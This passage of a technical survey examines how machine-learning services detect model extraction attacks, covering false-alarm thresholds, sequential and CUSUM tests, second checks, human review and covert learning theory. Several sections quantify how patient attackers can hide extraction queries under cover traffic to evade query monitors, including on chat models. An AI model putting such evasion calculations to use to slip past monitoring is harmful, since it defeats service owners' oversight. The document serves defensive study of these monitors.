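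Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, used the first kind of sampling. Their detector compares a window of 1,500 text queries with past honest traffic, using the same maximum mean discrepancy as VarDetect. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest windows, but each honest window was drawn at random from a pool of honest queries, not taken from one customer's traffic. The result shows that the detector rarely mistakes random variation for an attack, but it is little evidence of how often the detector would flag an honest customer who asks only about tax law. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* applied this kind of test to real chat traffic, with thresholds meant for 1% false alarms, and got false alarms in 11.6% of weeks.

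Once the service has scores from whole customers, it can set a conformal threshold, which works for any score and needs no assumption about its distribution. The service takes the scores of n past honest customers, sorts them from smallest to largest, and raises an alarm if a new customer's score is above the one in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and the brackets mean rounding up. If the new customer is honest and comes from the same population as the others, their score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands above position k is therefore at most α. With 9,999 past customers and α = 1/10,000, k is 9,999, so the threshold is the highest score of any past customer. With fewer past customers, the method cannot guarantee such a low rate.

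The guarantee covers only the average false-alarm rate across customers, so the same people can set off false alarms every day if there are few enough of them. It also fails when new customers differ from past ones, for example when a birdwatching app starts sending its users' phone pictures to the service. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* found false-alarm rates of nearly 2% in later weeks with conformal thresholds meant to keep them at 1%.

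Past traffic may also contain undetected attacks. In a test by Liu and colleagues, replacing 1% of the honest reference queries with attack queries left the false-alarm rate at 1.1%, but replacing 5% raised it to 62.7% because windows of honest queries looked unusual.

The service can avoid repeatedly flagging the same people by comparing customers with their own past behaviour. After a month, the telescope owner has sent 15,000 pictures, enough to estimate a 15% flag rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. The service can give this customer a threshold of 107 and leave everyone else's at 59. But a new account has no history, and a cloner who sends random photographs from the first day would set a baseline of 93%. The service therefore needs an upper limit on how far a baseline can move the threshold, and a check on customers who exceed it. The adjustment in *D-ADD*, which moves unusual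 pictures towards the class averages, addresses part of the problem of repeated flags without using a customer's history.

### Testing every day

A daily test gives each customer a new chance of a false alarm every day. At one in 10,000 per day, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁶⁵ ≈ 3.6%

assuming that the days are independent. Of a million honest customers, about 36,000 would therefore set off an alarm at some point in the year.

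The simplest correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With one test a day, keeping the yearly chance below 1% requires a daily chance below 1 in 36,500. On the bird service, this raises the threshold only from 59 flags to 61. The increase is small because the correction deals only with flags that arise by chance, so it hardly helps the telescope owner.

Dividing the error in this way requires the service to choose the number of tests in advance. An anytime-valid test removes this requirement, so the service can check after every query for as long as the account exists. The service can build such a test by keeping a running score for each customer, starting at 1. Each query multiplies the score by a factor that averages at most 1 for honest customers. The chance that an honest customer's score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α.

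For example, the service could compare two explanations of a customer's flags, an honest rate of 7% and a suspicious rate of 20%. Each flagged query multiplies the score by 0.20/0.07, or about 2.86, and each unflagged query multiplies it by 0.80/0.93, or about 0.86. For an honest customer, the average factor is

0.07 · (0.20/0.07) + 0.93 · (0.80/0.93) = 1

The service raises an alarm when a user's score reaches 10,000. A cloner who sends only random photographs reaches that score after about 10 queries, and one who sends equal numbers of random photographs and bird pictures reaches it after about 20. An ordinary customer's score usually shrinks towards zero, and the chance that it ever reaches 10,000 is at most one in 10,000.

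This guarantee depends on the assumed honest rate. The telescope owner's score grows by about 3% per query and passes 10,000 after roughly 310 queries, on the first day. To protect this customer, the service can compare an honest rate of 15% with a suspicious rate of 30%, which changes the factors to 2 and 0.82. The obvious cloner then sets off the alarm after about 15 queries instead of ten. But cloners whose queries are less than about 17% random photographs would probably avoid detection, because their scores would tend to shrink.

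*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* compared the two approaches on a detector that looks for groups of chat accounts working together. With a new test every week at a threshold meant to give a 1% false-alarm rate, a quarter of the runs without an attack produced an alarm within 16 weeks. The anytime-valid version keeps the chance of a false alarm at 1% however long it runs, but it detects attacks later. For an undisguised attack, its median alarm came in week 3, compared with week 1 for the weekly test. When half of the attack's prompts were ordinary, the median alarm came in week 15, compared with week 3, in the first set of weeks. In a later set, neither version usually detected this attack within 16 weeks.

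### A second check

The service can respond to a first alarm by looking more closely, and act only if a second, different test also raises an alarm. *Protecting Object Detection Models From Model Extraction Attack via Feature Space Coverage*, by Li, Pu and colleagues, describes a 2024 defence that works this way for object detectors, which find the objects in a picture, draw a box around each and name it.

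The first stage measures how quickly a customer's pictures cover the range of objects that the model knows. The owner chooses about 20,000 reference points from the features of the training images. For each customer, the service calculates the share of these points that are close to the customer's objects and divides it by the number of queries. Honest customers mostly send pictures of common objects, while a cloner wants examples of everything, so the cloner's coverage should grow faster. This stage looks for customers whose in-domain queries are unusually varied, not for out-of-domain queries.

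The second stage changes the answers to suspects and watches how they react. It moves the boxes around large objects by a random fraction of their width and height. The cloners in the experiments train a clone as they go and use it to choose their next pictures. Bad answers about large objects should make the clone pay less attention to them, so that it chooses fewer pictures containing them. The service then calculates

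P = (share of large objects after the change) / (share of large objects before it)

It calculates the share after the change from only the last 20% of the new queries, because the cloner needs time to retrain. If large objects fall from 40% of a customer's objects to 20%, P is 0.5. The service restricts customers whose P is below a threshold and clears the others. Honest customers do not usually choose their next pictures based on the positions of earlier boxes, so their P should stay near 1.

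Li and colleagues tested the defence on four detectors in each of three settings: everyday objects, driving and aerial images. Each of the 12 tests had 20 simulated honest users and eight attackers. They report overall accuracy and the false-alarm rate per user, which together give the number of attackers caught. The table combines the results of 11 tests and omits the other because its figures contradict each other.

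| Version | Honest users wrongly flagged | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 33 of 220 (15%) | 85 of 88 (97%) |
| Both stages | 10 of 220 (5%) | 74 of 88 (84%) |

The second check removed about two thirds of the false alarms, but it also cleared some attackers whom the first stage caught. If a second check on the bird service worked equally well, it would reduce the 100 daily false alarms to about 30 and the ten correct ones to about nine. The share of correct alarms would rise from 9% to 22%, which is still too low to justify automatic bans.

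This second check would also give misplaced boxes to about 15% of the honest users it is meant to protect, while the service decided whether they were attackers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which would be serious for a customer using the boxes to steer a car. The check may also miss attackers who choose all their pictures in advance, as the random version of Knockoff Nets does, because bad answers would not change what they send. A safer second check would leave the answers unchanged. It could, for example, run a slower detector that uses different features, or ask the customer what the pictures are for.

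### Human review

Pal and colleagues designed VarDetect to send its alarms to a security team, with several thresholds for alarms of different severity. If the team decides that an alarm was false, the owner can add the customer's queries to the detector's training data so that similar customers no longer trigger alarms. But a reviewer could clear a real cloner by mistake. If the owner then adds that customer's queries, the detector will learn to accept similar ones.

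Reviewers need to see an account's details and pictures as well as its score. A museum's account might have a verified address, a steady history and 20,000 pictures of birds, while a cloner's might contain unrelated pictures of ladders and teapots. A person can quickly recognise the difference, but the service would need permission to look at customers' pictures. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* also recommends human review before any action, partly because its monitor cannot distinguish a group of cloners from a company that is using several accounts to test a model.

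The number of alarms determines whether this is practical. If each review takes 15 minutes, 110 alarms a day need about 28 hours of work, or three or four full-time reviewers. Including the telescope owners would raise the total to more than 1,000 alarms a day, which would need over 30 reviewers. The service can avoid most of this work by giving each telescope owner a personal threshold once a reviewer has cleared them, so that the same pictures do not need another review the next day.

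### How much do the published false-alarm rates tell an owner?

Most researchers simulate honest customers by drawing random pictures from the test set of the model they are protecting. These simulated customers differ from one another only by chance, so the tests leave out the main cause of false alarms.

HODA's false alarm rate varied widely with the images that honest users sent. HODA flagged 0.02% of simulated honest users who sent CIFAR-10 test images, but 5.27% of those who sent STL-10 images. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues had set its threshold at the largest distance in 40,000 runs of 100 queries, all drawn from 4,000 test images, so each image appeared about 1,000 times.

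All of those 40,000 runs drew from a single collection of pictures, so the test could measure how much random draws from that collection vary, but not how much one customer's pictures differ from another's. If the runs had come from separate real customers, the largest distance would have been a conformal threshold with a false-alarm rate of about one in 40,000.

*D-ADD* calls test-set customers overly idealized and adds users whose pictures come from other collections or cover only three or seven classes. In these harder tests, its detector still caught 94% to 98% of attack queries at a 5% false-alarm rate per query. But each result uses a threshold fitted to the same unusual customers, and an owner has to choose the threshold before they arrive. The figures do not show how many of these customers would be flagged by a threshold based on ordinary ones. The HODA test with STL-10 measures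 this, so its 5.27% false-alarm rate is more useful to an owner than many of the lower rates.

Pal and colleagues measured the protection from automatic blocking at a threshold that also flags some honest customers whose queries contain unfamiliar classes. An owner who wants to serve these customers should therefore expect less protection than the results suggest.

Detectors can also lose their low false-alarm rates when others test them on a new kind of data. Li and colleagues adapted HODA to object detection and found that it flagged between 40% and 75% of honest users, whose pictures came from collections other than the model's own. They were testing a rival method and may not have tuned it well, but these rates are far above 0.02%. Liu and colleagues applied PRADA's original procedure to text, where it flagged 51.6% of honest users' query streams and only 49.0% of attackers'.

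Heavy users need separate tests because they have more chances to set off an alarm. *Let Them Steal* notes that a false-alarm rate per query may understate their risk, and simulates 500 honest sessions of 50 medical questions each and several kinds of heavy user. None of the heavy users set off the alarm. The most demanding kind, a student rapidly asking for definitions before an exam, had a suspicion score of 0.57 at the 95th percentile, just below the threshold of 0.60. A student who asks more questions than the simulated one might therefore set off the alarm.

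Many tests are also too small to confirm a low rate. In some of Li and colleagues' tests, the defence flagged none of the 20 honest users, which would not be surprising even if the true rate were 10%. Counting windows instead of independent customers or periods can make a test look larger than it is. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* reports no false alarms in 960 windows, but these came from only 24 weeks, and windows in the same week share the same news, deadlines and trends. With 24 independent weeks, the result rules out only rates above about 12%, compared with about 0.3% if all 960 windows were independent.

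An owner would need about 30,000 independent customer-days without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one per 10,000 customer-days. A large service could collect that many in a day by running the detector on its own traffic without acting on the alarms. But it would have to repeat the test over many weeks to see how the rate changes.

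## Must a cloner send out-of-domain queries at all?

A well-chosen threshold limits false alarms, but a detector can catch only cloners whose queries differ from those of honest customers. If a cloner sends the bird service 60,000 ordinary photographs of birds, the queries may not differ at all. Most research on detection assumes that attackers cannot get enough such photographs.

Atli and colleagues reject the assumption that a cloner must send out-of-domain queries, although their own filter depends on it. They expect a realistic attacker to find out what a service is for and collect matching pictures from research datasets, search engines and companies that sell data. The pictures don't need labels, because the victim's model will label them. Atli and colleagues conclude that a service selling large numbers of cheap queries cannot stop such an attacker.

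They argue for this without testing it. They predict that their filter would wrongly flag half of all honest queries, as a coin toss would. An owner could still set the false-alarm rate at 5% per query, but the filter would then catch only 5% of a cloner's queries. Judging users over a longer window would not help either, because a cloner and a customer who each sent 10,000 pictures would both collect about 500 flags.

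### How much in-domain data helps a cloner

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues measured how much a cloner gains from in-domain data. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate and a language model that was 83.6% accurate on MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Each attacker received a random share of the victim's training data, without the labels, and queried the victim for soft labels.

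A baseline attacker sent only this in-domain data. With 10% of the training data, its clones scored 79.2% on CIFAR-10 and 77.9% on MNLI. With 50%, they scored 92.1% and 81.9%, close to the scores of the victim models.

Other attackers sent the same in-domain data plus enough out-of-domain data to bring the total to the size of the victim's training set. For CIFAR-10, the added data was random pixels, pictures of house numbers or CIFAR-100 pictures. For MNLI, it was random letters, random words or sentences from Wikipedia. Another attacker used DFME, which generates its own images, and could send up to 20 million queries.

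The outside material helped most when in-domain data was scarce. It improved the clone by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, or about 500, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them. With 500 in-domain images, an attacker reached 47.2% by adding random pixels but 75.3% by adding images of house numbers. With 5,000 in-domain images, adding random pixels gave 82.6%, only about three points more than sending the in-domain images alone. Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to in-domain data matters more than how an attacker chooses its queries.

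Images of house numbers can help a clone learn to tell cats from dogs. Shafran and colleagues explain this with a victim that separates two classes by a straight line through the origin. Two queries anywhere along the line are enough to find its slope, even in a region from which no customer ever sends inputs. If the line bends once on each side of the domain, an attacker who does not know where the domain lies needs at least six queries to trace it, and at least ten if there are two more bends on each side. Outside queries are therefore useful only if the victim behaves similarly inside and outside its domain.

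To test this explanation, they changed how the victims answered unfamiliar inputs. As in Adaptive Misinformation, the victims now gave false answers when their confidence was below a threshold. These answers looked plausible and stayed consistent for similar inputs. Out-of-domain queries then lost most of their value, and many clones did no better than the baseline attacker's, or did worse. The effect was weaker when attackers sent the MNLI victim random words or Wikipedia sentences, because these resemble that victim's own data.

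The strictest settings are not very informative, because the thresholds also affected honest customers. At a threshold of 75%, the changed CIFAR-10 victim was still 91.4% accurate. At 95% its accuracy fell to 60.4%, and at 99% it fell to 2.3%, because the victim gave false answers to nearly everyone. Shafran and colleagues present the change as a way to study attacks and do not recommend it as a defence.

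Their attackers also took in-domain data from the victim's own training set, an advantage few real attackers have. Photographs of the same subjects from the web might be less useful. Shafran and colleagues suggest that separate in-domain data could work equally well, but they do not measure the difference.

### Does someone with the images still need the victim?

*D-ADD* argues that anyone with enough in-domain data has no need to clone a model, because they could train a comparable one in other ways. It therefore assumes that attackers have little of this data. Some attack queries can still be in-domain, as long as honest users' queries resemble the training data more, on the whole, than attackers' queries do. The paper says detection would be impossible without this assumption.

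The weakness of this argument is that unlabelled pictures are not enough to train a classifier. An attacker with 60,000 bird photographs still needs a species label for each one, and can get those labels by querying the victim model for a small fee.

To test what the victim adds beyond these labels, Shafran and colleagues trained clones on the same in-domain data with the victim's soft labels, its hard labels, or the true labels from the original dataset. The three kinds of clone were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. Soft labels helped somewhat when the attacker had very little in-domain data. Otherwise the victim was only a "labeling oracle" that saved the attacker what the labels would cost elsewhere.

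This result also makes it less useful to hide the probabilities from suspected cloners. Doing so can make a clone much worse if it is trained on unrelated photographs, but would barely affect one trained on plenty of in-domain pictures.

Whether cloning pays therefore depends on prices. Suppose the owner collected n examples, at a cost of c each, and paid p to label each one. The attacker uses nₐ examples, at a cost of cₐ each, and pays the service pₐ per query. Leaving out the cost of training, the attacker saves money if

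nₐ(pₐ + cₐ) < n(p + c)

Shafran and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10, whose pictures they treat as free because anyone can download similar ones. At 2024 prices, labelling all 60,000 would cost about $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. A DFME attacker making 20 million queries would save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012. *Knockoff Nets* quotes prices of one to two dollars per thousand queries, which is 8 to 17 times that limit.

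At those prices, an attacker with the 60,000 pictures would pay the service only $60 to $120 for labels. This is a large saving in relative terms, but $2,000 is a small sum for a company that could use an image classifier. Shafran and colleagues use such comparisons to argue that researchers often exaggerate the practical threat of cloning.

They also calculate that an attacker with only 5% of the training images could pay up to 80 cents per label without spending more than the owner. This comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, because the clone would be much worse than the original. Even with 10% of the training images, the clone was 16 points less accurate than the original.

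### Everyday photographs and retina scans

For everyday photographs, both arguments are largely right. Anyone can download pictures of teapots, so an attacker can easily avoid sending out-of-domain queries, as Atli and colleagues say. But almost anyone can label a teapot for a few cents, so the attacker has little reason to clone the service, as *D-ADD* says. Detection fails on such a service, but the owner may not lose much. The owner would lose more if the service recognised thousands of categories, because competitors would then need many more labels.

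Bird photographs are also easy to find, but labelling them takes someone who can tell an indigo bunting from a blue grosbeak. The victim's labels for birds are therefore more useful to an attacker than labels for teapots.

Labels for retina scans cost much more because they require an eye specialist. If a specialist needs one minute per scan, 60,000 scans take 1,000 hours. A service that charged the same as the photograph services would label them for $60 to $120, and even at 50 times that price it would probably cost less than the specialist. The argument that an attacker with in-domain data doesn't need the victim therefore fails here. Shafran and colleagues themselves say that the victim may be the cheapest source of labels for medical data.

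Scans are harder to collect than photographs of birds, and most people cannot get thousands of them, which supports the assumption behind detection. But a rival manufacturer of eye cameras or a chain of clinics might already have them, and some collections are public. The retina images that Atli and colleagues used as the owner's private data came from a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning website.

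Their filter caught almost all ImageNet queries to the retina classifier, but those queries had produced a fairly poor clone. An attacker with real scans would probably get a better clone, and the filter would not flag the scans. The high detection rate is therefore weak evidence of protection from the attackers a medical service's owner has most reason to fear.

Every honest customer has in-domain data, or the service would be useless to them. The assumption behind detection is safest when each customer has only a few examples and cannot easily gather more, as with patients who upload their own scans. It is weakest when one customer, such as a large hospital, legitimately has enough data to train a clone.

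### What is provable about watching queries?

An attacker with in-domain pictures can send them in random order. For some other models, random examples are not enough, and the attacker has to choose inputs carefully to learn how the model works. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, prove that for certain simple models these chosen inputs need not look unusual, if a standard assumption in cryptography is true.

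They imagine a biologist whose experiments are visible to everyone in the laboratory. She wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its behaviour without letting observers learn anything useful. In cloning, the attacker is the biologist and the service's detector is the observer.

A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions. The first is that it learns. Let L(h) be the share of inputs that a model h gets wrong, and let H be the set of models that the learner is willing to consider. With high probability, the algorithm must find a model h in H with

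L(h) ≤ min L(h′) + ε

where the minimum is over all models h′ in H, and ε is a small error that the learner accepts.

The second condition is privacy. Some program must be able to produce fake records of the learner's queries and answers using only random examples of the victim's behaviour. An observer with a realistic amount of computing time must be unable to tell these records from real ones. Such an observer therefore learns no more from watching the real queries than they could from random examples.

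The simplest victim in the paper is a noisy parity function with a secret n-bit string k. For an n-bit input x, it counts the positions where both x and k have a 1. The answer is 0 if the count is even and 1 if it is odd, but the function flips the answer with probability 1/√n before returning it. If k is 0110 and x is 1101, the second position is the only one where both have a 1, so the answer before noise is 1.

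Without noise, anyone could find k from about n random examples by solving a system of linear equations. The noisy version is called learning parity with noise (LPN), and cryptographers assume that no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. The problem is easy for someone who can choose the inputs. In the example, changing the third bit of x gives 1111, which has 1s in two of the same positions as k, so the answer changes to 0. This shows that the third bit of k is 1, and repeating such comparisons averages out the noise.

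A detector can easily notice pairs of inputs that differ in one bit. Canetti and Karchmer construct queries that serve the same purpose but look random to anyone without the learner's private information, much as an encrypted message does. The similarity is close enough that, with small changes, two people can use the method to agree on a secret key. They prove that their method works for noisy parity functions if the low-noise version of LPN is hard. They also give a method for decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features.

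False answers do not necessarily defeat covert learning either. In another version, the observer can change the answers, but the learner also has some random examples that it knows to be correct. With high probability, the learner then either notices the changes and stops, or still finds a good model.

Karchmer (2022) applies these ideas to defences against cloning. He calls a defence "observational" if it looks for cloning by statistically analysing a client's queries. This description fits the filter by Atli and colleagues and per-user detectors such as VarDetect. A defence is complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model.

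The published version, *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023), proves that an efficient observational defence cannot be both complete, in a basic sense, and sound for models computable by polynomial-size decision trees. The proof relies on a stronger assumption, that LPN remains hard even for algorithms that run for somewhat longer than polynomial time. The attacker does not need to know how the detector works and can choose all the queries in advance. A better statistical test or a longer window would therefore not solve the problem for these models.

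The paper also shows that an observational defence can be provably secure, meaning that nobody can clone the model efficiently. This holds if the model is hard to learn from the queries that honest customers send and the defence stops every client who sends anything else.

### What follows for deep networks?

A neural network can compute the same function as a decision tree, so the theorem implies that, under the same assumption, no observational defence can be guaranteed to protect every network. A guarantee for a particular network would have to rely on some special property of that network.

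This does not show that an attacker can use covert learning to copy an image classifier. A small decision tree that tests individual pixels would probably be a very poor substitute for a bird classifier. The disguise is also unsuitable for images. The queries to a parity function look like random strings of bits, which are normal inputs for that function, but as pictures they would look like random pixels, and even a simple filter could reject them. The 2023 paper extends the method to inputs whose bits are independent but not equally likely to be 0 or 1, though only for functions that depend on very few bits. This extension does not cover photographs, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

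Covert learning is also useful only when random examples are not enough to learn the model. They are usually enough for image classifiers, which owners train on labelled examples from the domain. An attacker with similar pictures can train a copy in much the same way, using the victim's labels, and doesn't need disguised queries. For deep networks, ordinary in-domain data is therefore a more serious problem for detection than the theorem is.

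More recent theoretical work does not close this gap. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework to learners who use remote quantum computers and data, a setting even further from image classifiers.

### Defences that do not sort the queries

An owner can also stop trying to separate attackers from customers and make the model itself harder to copy. One way is to train it for two goals at once, by minimising

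L_honest − λ · L_clone

Here L_honest is the model's error on ordinary inputs, L_clone is the error of a clone trained on its answers, and λ is the weight the owner gives to the second goal. Calculating L_clone exactly would mean training a new clone after every small change to the model, so the owner must approximate it. The owner can imitate an attacker's queries by altering the service's own images, and can combine the answers of several different networks. Running several networks for every query takes more computation, and training them takes longer.

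This approach needs no record of users and no examples of out-of-domain queries. But it can do little about an attacker with in-domain data. Honest customers need correct species labels for their bird photographs, so the attacker gets them too, and the experiment by Shafran and colleagues suggests that these labels are all the attacker needs. They note that no defence can really stop an attacker who samples only from the domain without making the model less useful there.

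Atli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend more research on watermarks and fingerprints, which help an owner show that another model is a copy. These do not prevent cloning, but they may discourage someone who wants to sell access to the clone. The watermarking method they discuss works only if the owner can query the suspected copy, so it does not help against a company that uses its clone privately.

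## What does a patient attacker gain by going slowly?

An attacker with a limited supply of bird pictures can use them as cover queries, which are ordinary-looking queries sent to hide the attack queries. Suppose one account sends the bird service 500 pictures a day, and the service raises an alarm at 59 flags in a day. If 11 of the pictures are random photographs and the rest are birds, the account averages about 44 flags a day and has a 0.9% daily chance of an alarm. A twelfth random photograph raises that chance to 1.3%. Sending 100,000 random photographs at 11 a day takes 9,091 days, or about 25 years.

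The attacker would probably not last that long, because even a small daily chance of an alarm adds up. At 11 photographs a day, the first alarm comes on average after about 108 days and 1,200 random photographs. Slowing down further helps until the rate falls to two a day. At that rate, about 10,000 photographs get through before the first alarm, over about 14 years. The attacker reaches 100,000 only if the service's response to alarms is mild, such as a day's delay.

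### Counting over a longer period

A daily count resets at midnight, so the service doesn't detect an account that is slightly above average every day. Suppose the service counts flags over 30 days instead. An honest customer gets about 1,050 flags in 15,000 queries, with a standard deviation of 31, and has a chance of just under one in 10,000 of reaching 1,169. If the alarm is set at 1,169, an attacker who wants to keep the chance of triggering it below 1% can send only 52 random photographs in 30 days, compared with 330 (11 a day) under the daily count.

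Part of this difference comes from comparing a 1% chance of an alarm per month with a 1% chance per day. To keep the chance of an alarm from the daily count below 1% for a whole month, the attacker could send only three a day, or 90 a month. The monthly count is still stricter, and it raises fewer false alarms because the service tests each customer once a month instead of 30 times.

The limit for other periods follows from the spread of the honest count. Over n queries, its standard deviation is √(0.07 · 0.93 · n). A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 puts the threshold about 3.72 standard deviations above the honest average, and the attacker's own average has to stay about 2.33 below the threshold. That leaves room for 1.39 standard deviations of extra flags. Each random photograph that replaces a bird adds 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86 flags on average, so the number a that the attacker can send is

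a ≈ 1.39 · √(0.0651 · n) / 0.86 ≈ 0.41 √n

The normal approximation gives 9 photographs a day and 51 a month. The exact figures are 11 and 52, because high counts are slightly more common than the approximation assumes.

An attacker who sends thirty times as many queries can hide only about five and a half times as many attack queries among them. If the service kept its data on past queries forever, an attacker would need about 59 billion queries to hide 100,000 random photographs, which would cost $59 million at a dollar per thousand queries.

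The square-root rule holds only if the service knows each customer's honest flag rate. Suppose these rates follow a bell curve centred on 7% with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and the service uses one threshold for everyone. An attacker whose bird pictures have a typical flag rate can then send about 34 random photographs a day under a daily count, which is 1,020 in 30 days, or about 1,200 in the same period under a monthly count. The longer count is no better here because a customer with a high flag rate has a high rate all month. To benefit from a longer count, the service has to compare each customer with their own past behaviour.

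### The same rule for chat models

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* derives a square-root rule for language models. Here the attacker wants answers on one subject, such as mathematics, that honest users also ask about. If a share p of honest queries concerns this subject and a share c of the attacker's queries does, each query gives an ideal monitor this much evidence on average:

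d = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p))

When c is close to p, this is roughly (c − p)² / (2p(1 − p)). The attacker stays hidden while the total over n queries is below ln(1/α), where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. The number of useful queries beyond the honest share is then at most about

√(2p(1 − p) · n · ln(1/α))

In the paper's chat logs, p is 1.48%. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 queries a week, with α at 1%, the attacker could send about 51 more questions than the roughly 291 that an honest mix of the same size would contain. The attacker would then get about 342 useful answers.

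The calculation assumes that queries are independent, that the attacker's questions look exactly like those of honest users on the same subject, and that the monitor knows which accounts to watch and what mix to expect. Real monitors fall far short of this. In one of the paper's attacks, half the queries were real users' mathematics questions, and the paper's formula implies that an ideal monitor would need only three or four queries to detect it. The paper's three main detectors, which had to search for the attack among ordinary accounts, caught it in at most 4% of later weeks. The rule therefore shows what the best possible monitor could achieve, and an attacker may get away with much more.

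### How long does detection take?

An anytime-valid test raises an alarm when a customer's running score reaches 1/α. It is easier to see how long this takes by adding logarithms instead of multiplying factors. Let P₀ be the distribution of one period's observations from an honest customer and P₁ the distribution from an attacker. The logarithm of the attacker's score grows on average by the relative entropy

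D = Σ P₁(x) ln(P₁(x)/P₀(x))

per period. It has to reach ln(1/α), so the average time to detection is about

ln(1/α) / D

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* gives this formula for the best possible sequential test (a test that can stop as soon as it has enough evidence). The formula applies only when observations in different periods are independent, the attack continues at the same rate, and the service knows both distributions. It also leaves out the small amount by which the score overshoots its limit.

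For the bird service, ln(10,000) is 9.21. The table shows how long an account that sends 500 pictures a day could continue if the test were tuned to that account's exact flag rate.

| Random photographs per day | Evidence per day (D) | Days until the alarm | Random photographs sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.27 | 7 | 80 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 34 | 170 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 206 | 410 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 817 | 820 |

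The attacker who sends 11 photographs a day would go undetected for 108 days under the daily count but only about a week under this test. Halving the rate cuts the daily evidence to about a quarter, so detection takes four times as long and the attacker gets about twice as many photographs through, as the square-root rule predicts.

The service does not know the attacker's flag rate in advance, and a test that assumes a badly wrong rate can be useless. A test that compares an honest flag rate of 7% with a suspicious rate of 20% misses this attacker, whose flag rate is only 8.9%. Its score tends to grow only if more than about 6% of the account's queries, or 32 a day, are random photographs. The service can instead run several tests with different suspicious rates and average their scores, which keeps the same guarantee against false alarms. With four tests, one of which has the right rate,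 the alarm comes about a day later than in the table.

If the service does not know the distributions either, it can rank each period's score among past honest scores, as in conformal testing. No score can rank higher than first, which limits how much the service can learn from one period. With the 320 past windows in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, one week adds at most 2.24 to the logarithm, so even an obvious attack takes about three weeks to detect at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

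Such delays can leave the attacker better off despite the wasted queries. In the paper's first set of weeks, using half the queries as cover usually delayed the alarm from week 3 to week 15. The paper estimates that a small language model trained on the answers would have gained 15.5 percentage points on school mathematics problems by week 15, compared with 12.7 by week 3.

### Running totals

A patient attacker could exploit a running score that has no lower limit. The score falls while a customer behaves honestly, so after a long honest history it has further to rise before it raises an alarm. Suppose an account sends only bird pictures for a year and then starts adding 11 random photographs a day. A test tuned to that rate would take another 347 days to raise an alarm.

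CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, avoids this by never letting the total fall below zero. *SafeDream* (2026), which detects attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules over several messages, uses it in the form

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + xₜ − κ)

where xₜ is the latest evidence and κ is an allowance for normal behaviour. The detector raises an alarm when G reaches a limit A. *SafeDream* credits the method to Page (1954) and cites a proof by Moustakides (1986) that it minimises the delay in detecting a change at a given false-alarm rate.

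On the bird service, xₜ could be the number of flags that day, with an allowance of 40 and an alarm when the running total reaches 30. An honest customer averages 35 flags a day, so the total keeps falling back to zero and reaches 30 less than once in 10,000 days on average. An account that starts sending 11 random photographs a day averages about 44 flags, so its total rises by four or five a day and reaches 30 in about a week, whatever the account did before.

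The allowance also helps a slow attacker stay below the alarm limit. Two random photographs a day add fewer than two flags, while the service subtracts five more than the honest average, so the total rarely climbs far. A lower allowance catches slower attackers, but the service then has to raise the alarm limit to avoid false alarms, so it detects faster attackers later. A service could keep two totals, one to catch slow attackers and one to catch fast ones.

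### What a long memory costs

A service that keeps only flags needs little storage. CUSUM needs one number per account, and a 30-day count needs 30. Detectors that compare the queries themselves need far more. The *D-ADD* detector stores about one kilobyte of features per query, so a month of 500 queries a day takes 15 megabytes per account. One gigabyte would then hold about 70 accounts, compared with 16,000 when the window is 64 queries.

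Keeping a running total for each customer also protects privacy less than it seems to, because the service must keep the pictures behind the total, some of them perhaps for months, so that someone can review an alarm. The service could store only the flagged pictures, but 7% of an honest customer's pictures is still a lot to keep for that long. If it deleted them after a week, it might have to judge a customer by the total without being able to check the older pictures.

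The most serious drawback is that old evidence about honest behaviour becomes outdated. A new phone camera could raise the honest flag rate from 7% to 8.9%, which is the attacker's rate at 11 random photographs a day. CUSUM would then raise an alarm on honest customers within about a week. A daily count would rarely detect the change, for the same reason it rarely detects the attacker. Any test sensitive enough to catch a slow attacker will also react to small changes in honest behaviour.

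*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* found that thresholds set once on early weeks no longer worked in later ones, so its monitor compares each week with a baseline from the previous four. However, an attacker who increases their query rate gradually can shift that baseline.

### Measured effects of cover queries

Juuti and colleagues estimated how many cover queries an attacker would need to evade PRADA, which looks for unnatural distances between a user's queries. They assumed the attacker knows the detector and its threshold, and calculated how many extra distances would make the whole set look normal.

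| Classifier | Attack | Attack queries | Cover queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Altered seeds | 1,600 | 14,274 |
| Digits | Altered seeds, random target classes | 1,600 | 4,764 |
| Digits | Random pixels, then images near class boundaries | 10,000 | 79,980 |
| Signs | Altered seeds | 6,680 | 41,160 |
| Signs | Altered seeds, random target classes | 6,680 | 19,986 |
| Signs | Random pixels, then images near class boundaries | 10,000 | 99,990 |
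| Signs | Altered colours | 6,680 | 39,972 |

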